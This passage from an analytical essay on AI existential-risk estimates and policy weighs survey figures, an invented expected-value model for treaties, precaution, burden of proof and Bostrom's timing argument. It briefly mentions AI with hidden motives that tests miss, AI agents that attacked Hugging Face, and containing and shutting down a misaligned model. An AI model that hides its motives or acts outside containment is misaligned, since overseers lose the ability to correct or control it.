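The surveys also sample different people. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent when asked almost the same question as the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend and partly to an added condition that AI development continues unimpeded. Self-selection is also a problem in surveys of researchers, though a milder one. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who are not worried may never have opened the invitation. About 15 percent of those invited replied to that survey, and 10 percent to the next one. On the other hand, AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample has too few people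 from frontier companies, which now publish less.

Some figures are not probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel report, 23 percent was the experts' prediction of what share of the panel would later say that the rapid future was the best match, according to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The report at first seemed to give it as the chance that progress will be rapid, which the institute would need to combine its slow and rapid futures into one estimate. The institute corrected the wording.

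Officials who ask chatbots how large the existential risk from AI is will find more agreement than exists among researchers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10 percent, and nine-tenths of the answers were between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The corresponding range for human researchers in 2023 was 0 to 70 percent. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, including the surveys.

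None of these estimates is a measured frequency, and none shows whether international rules would help. A researcher who answers "10 percent" may expect strict rules and think the remaining danger is unavoidable, or may expect no rules and think a treaty could remove most of the danger.

### A worked calculation

To decide about rules, a government has to separate three quantities that the surveys combine. Let *b* be the chance that AI is benign by default, *p* the chance of catastrophe if it is not and no global rules exist, and *e* the share of that danger that the rules would remove. The rules then reduce the chance of catastrophe by

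(1 − *b*) × *p* × *e*.

Suppose *b* is 0.9, *p* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.3. Without rules, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percent, which happens to match the researchers' median estimate in 2023. The rules would remove 30 percent of that risk, lowering the chance of catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points.

Rules can also cause disasters, such as a war over enforcement or a lasting tyranny. These could happen even if AI is benign, so a high *b* reduces the benefit of the rules but not the risk they add. The table compares a strict treaty with a light package of common tests and incident reports. All the inputs are invented, and each of the last three rows changes only one of them.

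| | Strict treaty | Tests and reports |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI is benign (*b*) | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of catastrophe otherwise (*p*) | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the danger removed (*e*) | 30% | 5% |
| Benefit | 1.5 points | 0.25 points |
| Risk that the rules add | 1 point | 0.1 points |
| Net benefit | 0.5 points | 0.15 points |
| Harmful if *b* is above | 93% | 96% |
| Harmful if *p* is below | 33% | 20% |
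| Harmful if *e* is below | 20% | 2% |

The strict treaty does more good if the inputs are right, but a small change in *b* would make it harmful. If *b* were 50 percent, its benefit would be 7.5 points and the decision would be easy. At 99 percent, the benefit would be 0.15 points, and even the light package would do more harm than good unless it added almost no risk.

The MIT FutureTech study is the closest thing to evidence about *e*. Its experts thought precautions would remove roughly 40 to 60 percent of the danger from the five risks in the table above. But these precautions include everything companies and national governments might do alone, and Saeri and colleagues concede that the experts may have imagined different measures. The share of the danger that only global rules could remove may be much smaller. It could even be negative if a treaty held back only careful developers, in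 which case the treaty would be a mistake however dangerous AI was.

A government can use the formula even if its advisers disagree. Suppose most of them put *b* at 99 percent and a pessimistic minority puts it at 50 percent, and the government gives the two views weights of 60 and 40 percent. Its own *b* is then about 79 percent, and it estimates the strict treaty's benefit at 3.1 points, compared with 0.15 points if it had followed only the majority. With these numbers, the treaty is worthwhile once the pessimists get more than about 12 percent of the weight. To ignore them, a government therefore has to be confident that they are wrong, not just find the optimists more convincing.

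### Small chances of enormous harm

Expected value weights each outcome by its probability. On this principle, even a 0.1 percent chance that AI will kill 100 million people warrants action, because it amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, and few governments would ignore a disaster that was certain to kill that many.

But the same reasoning can justify almost anything. Suppose someone claims that a harmless-looking program has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending humanity. If a million billion people might otherwise live in the future, that comes to a million expected deaths, and banning the program seems urgent. But nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance, even though the expected deaths differ by a factor of a thousand. Someone else could just as easily claim that the program has a tiny chance of saving humanity.

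This is a good reason to ignore probabilities that are both tiny and invented, but a weak reason to ignore an estimate of 5 or 10 percent. A figure of 0.1 percent lies in between, and is worth acting on if there is a reason to believe it. Astronomers can justify their estimates for asteroid impacts by counting craters and tracking orbits.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, think that even the larger estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can predict car accidents from past accidents, and an astronomer can predict an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. People who forecast extinction from AI have no past cases and no comparable theory, so they have to rely on judgement. Nobody can check that judgement, because a good record of predicting elections is little evidence that someone can predict an event that has never happened.

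Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such forecasts should not be treated as measurements, as the gap between 2042 and 2098 illustrates. But a government that turns down a treaty because the danger is unproven is also making an unstated judgement about *b*, *p* and *e*. Their preference for resilience also depends on such a judgement, because resilience is enough only if the pessimists are wrong.

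### Precaution and the burden of proof

Precaution gives more weight to irreversible mistakes. Uuk and colleagues apply it to their own finding that the evidence for loss of control is only "weakly plausible". They reject inaction because a loss of control might be irreversible, while weak evidence can improve. They recommend sustained spending on better tests, without alarm and without taking resources from better-documented dangers. They also want regulators to adjust the standard of evidence to the type of risk, since a danger with a complicated chain of causes will always look less well supported than a simple one. Adjusting the standard is reasonable for loss of control, but it could also excuse weak evidence for any fear that is complicated enough.

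Precaution can count against a treaty too. If Caplan is right that a totalitarian world government might last for a thousand years, creating one would be another mistake that nobody could correct. The principle is a clear guide only where one mistake is much easier to undo than the other. It clearly supports a system of incident reports, which countries can abandon within a year if it proves useless, but not a worldwide network for monitoring researchers.

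When the evidence is weak, a decision often depends on who has the burden of proof. Doubt favours release if a government must show that a model is dangerous before stopping it, but favours delay if the developer must show that the model is safe enough. TechTarget points out that aviation, nuclear power and medicine put the burden on the developer, with mandatory tests and slow introduction even where a disaster is unlikely. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk management frameworks would class a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable.

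American legislators have proposed very different answers, which Common Dreams described in September:

- **The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act**, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently forbid AI that could exceed human cognitive abilities. It would also pause advanced development until a new agency had set safeguards.
- **A Senate bill** planned by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would give developers a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and let the government block models it considered unsafe.
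- **The Frontier Act**, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require transparency, independent evaluation and reports of serious incidents.

The Sanders and Casar bill would prohibit superintelligence regardless of any evidence that it is safe. The Senate bill divides the burden between developers, who would have to take care, and officials, who would have to find a model unsafe before blocking it. The Frontier Act mainly produces evidence for others to use.

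Requiring developers to prove that an AI is completely safe would amount to a ban, because tests cannot rule out hidden motives. Medicine has a more workable standard, which requires a drug company to show in trials that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, not that the drug is harmless. But a drug trial can fail without endangering anyone outside it, which may not be true of a test of the most capable AI. Developers of such AI might instead have to show that they can contain a model and shut it down even if it is misaligned. Countries would need similar standards, or developers could move to wherever the requirements were weakest.

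### The cost of delay

Waiting for better evidence also means more deaths if AI would save lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure disease and ageing.

He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. Launching it immediately, rather than never, then increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

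That threshold is much less relevant to policy than it looks. It depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would give 33 percent. The threshold also compares launching now with never launching, whereas most proposed rules would only delay superintelligence. And it counts only people alive today. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, Bostrom said he would not argue that this is the correct view. If future generations count, extinction is far worse and a delay matters less. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

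A fairer test is how many lives each year of delay would lose. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8 percent of humanity. Even if superintelligence would end all deaths on the day it arrived, a year's delay would save more existing lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. The strict treaty in the worked example, with its net benefit of half a point, could therefore justify a delay of about eight months. Plan A's ten-year delay would have to reduce the risk by about 8 points, which is impossible if the risk is only 5 percent but a modest reduction if MIRI is right.

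In Bostrom's own models, waiting does more harm than this, because everyone has the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, about three times the current death rate. Even so, waiting is often the best choice. If the initial danger is low, it is usually best to launch at once, and if it is higher, to wait for up to several years. The best wait is longest when safety research makes fairly slow progress. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is hardly any, waiting achieves little.

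In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. Researchers could learn most during the pause because they would have the actual system to study. This plan assumes that the system stays contained during the pause, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not in general use when they did so.

### Keeping options open

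In one of Bostrom's models, developers test the system repeatedly during a pause, launch it early if it keeps passing, and wait longer if it keeps failing. This does better than any launch date fixed in advance because the decision can use the test results. The same reasoning supports Fist and Khan's proposal to build the means of slowing AI research now and decide later whether to use them.

In the worked example, suppose that governments prepare to enforce a strict treaty but adopt it only if they get a clear warning that AI is dangerous. Preparing adds 0.1 points of risk. In the 10 percent of cases where AI is not benign, the treaty would remove 15 points of risk and add 1, a net reduction of 14. If the warning always comes in time, the plan reduces risk by 0.1 × 14 − 0.1 = 1.3 points, compared with 0.5 for adopting the treaty immediately. The plan does better mainly because it avoids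 the treaty's added risk where AI is benign.

If the chance of a timely warning is only 50 percent, the plan is worth 0.6 points, barely better than acting now. Below about 43 percent, acting now is better. The choice between preparing and acting now therefore depends largely on how likely a timely warning is, which has long been disputed. Shah expected AI to fail in survivable ways first, which favours preparing, while MIRI expects the first clear failure to be the last, which favours acting now.

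A warning is also useless if governments ignore it. Bostrom says the value of safety tests depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to respond to the results, and OpenAI released Astra despite its outside testers' doubts. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing, before any of them has a particular model to defend, on which test results or incidents would trigger a pause.

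Acting too early can also limit what governments can do later. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes before it can do much good, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another one when it matters. Campaigners who predict a disaster that doesn't happen may be taken less seriously the next time. A pause with an exemption for national security could move AI work into military programmes, where outsiders would see less of it and later rules would be harder to enforce.
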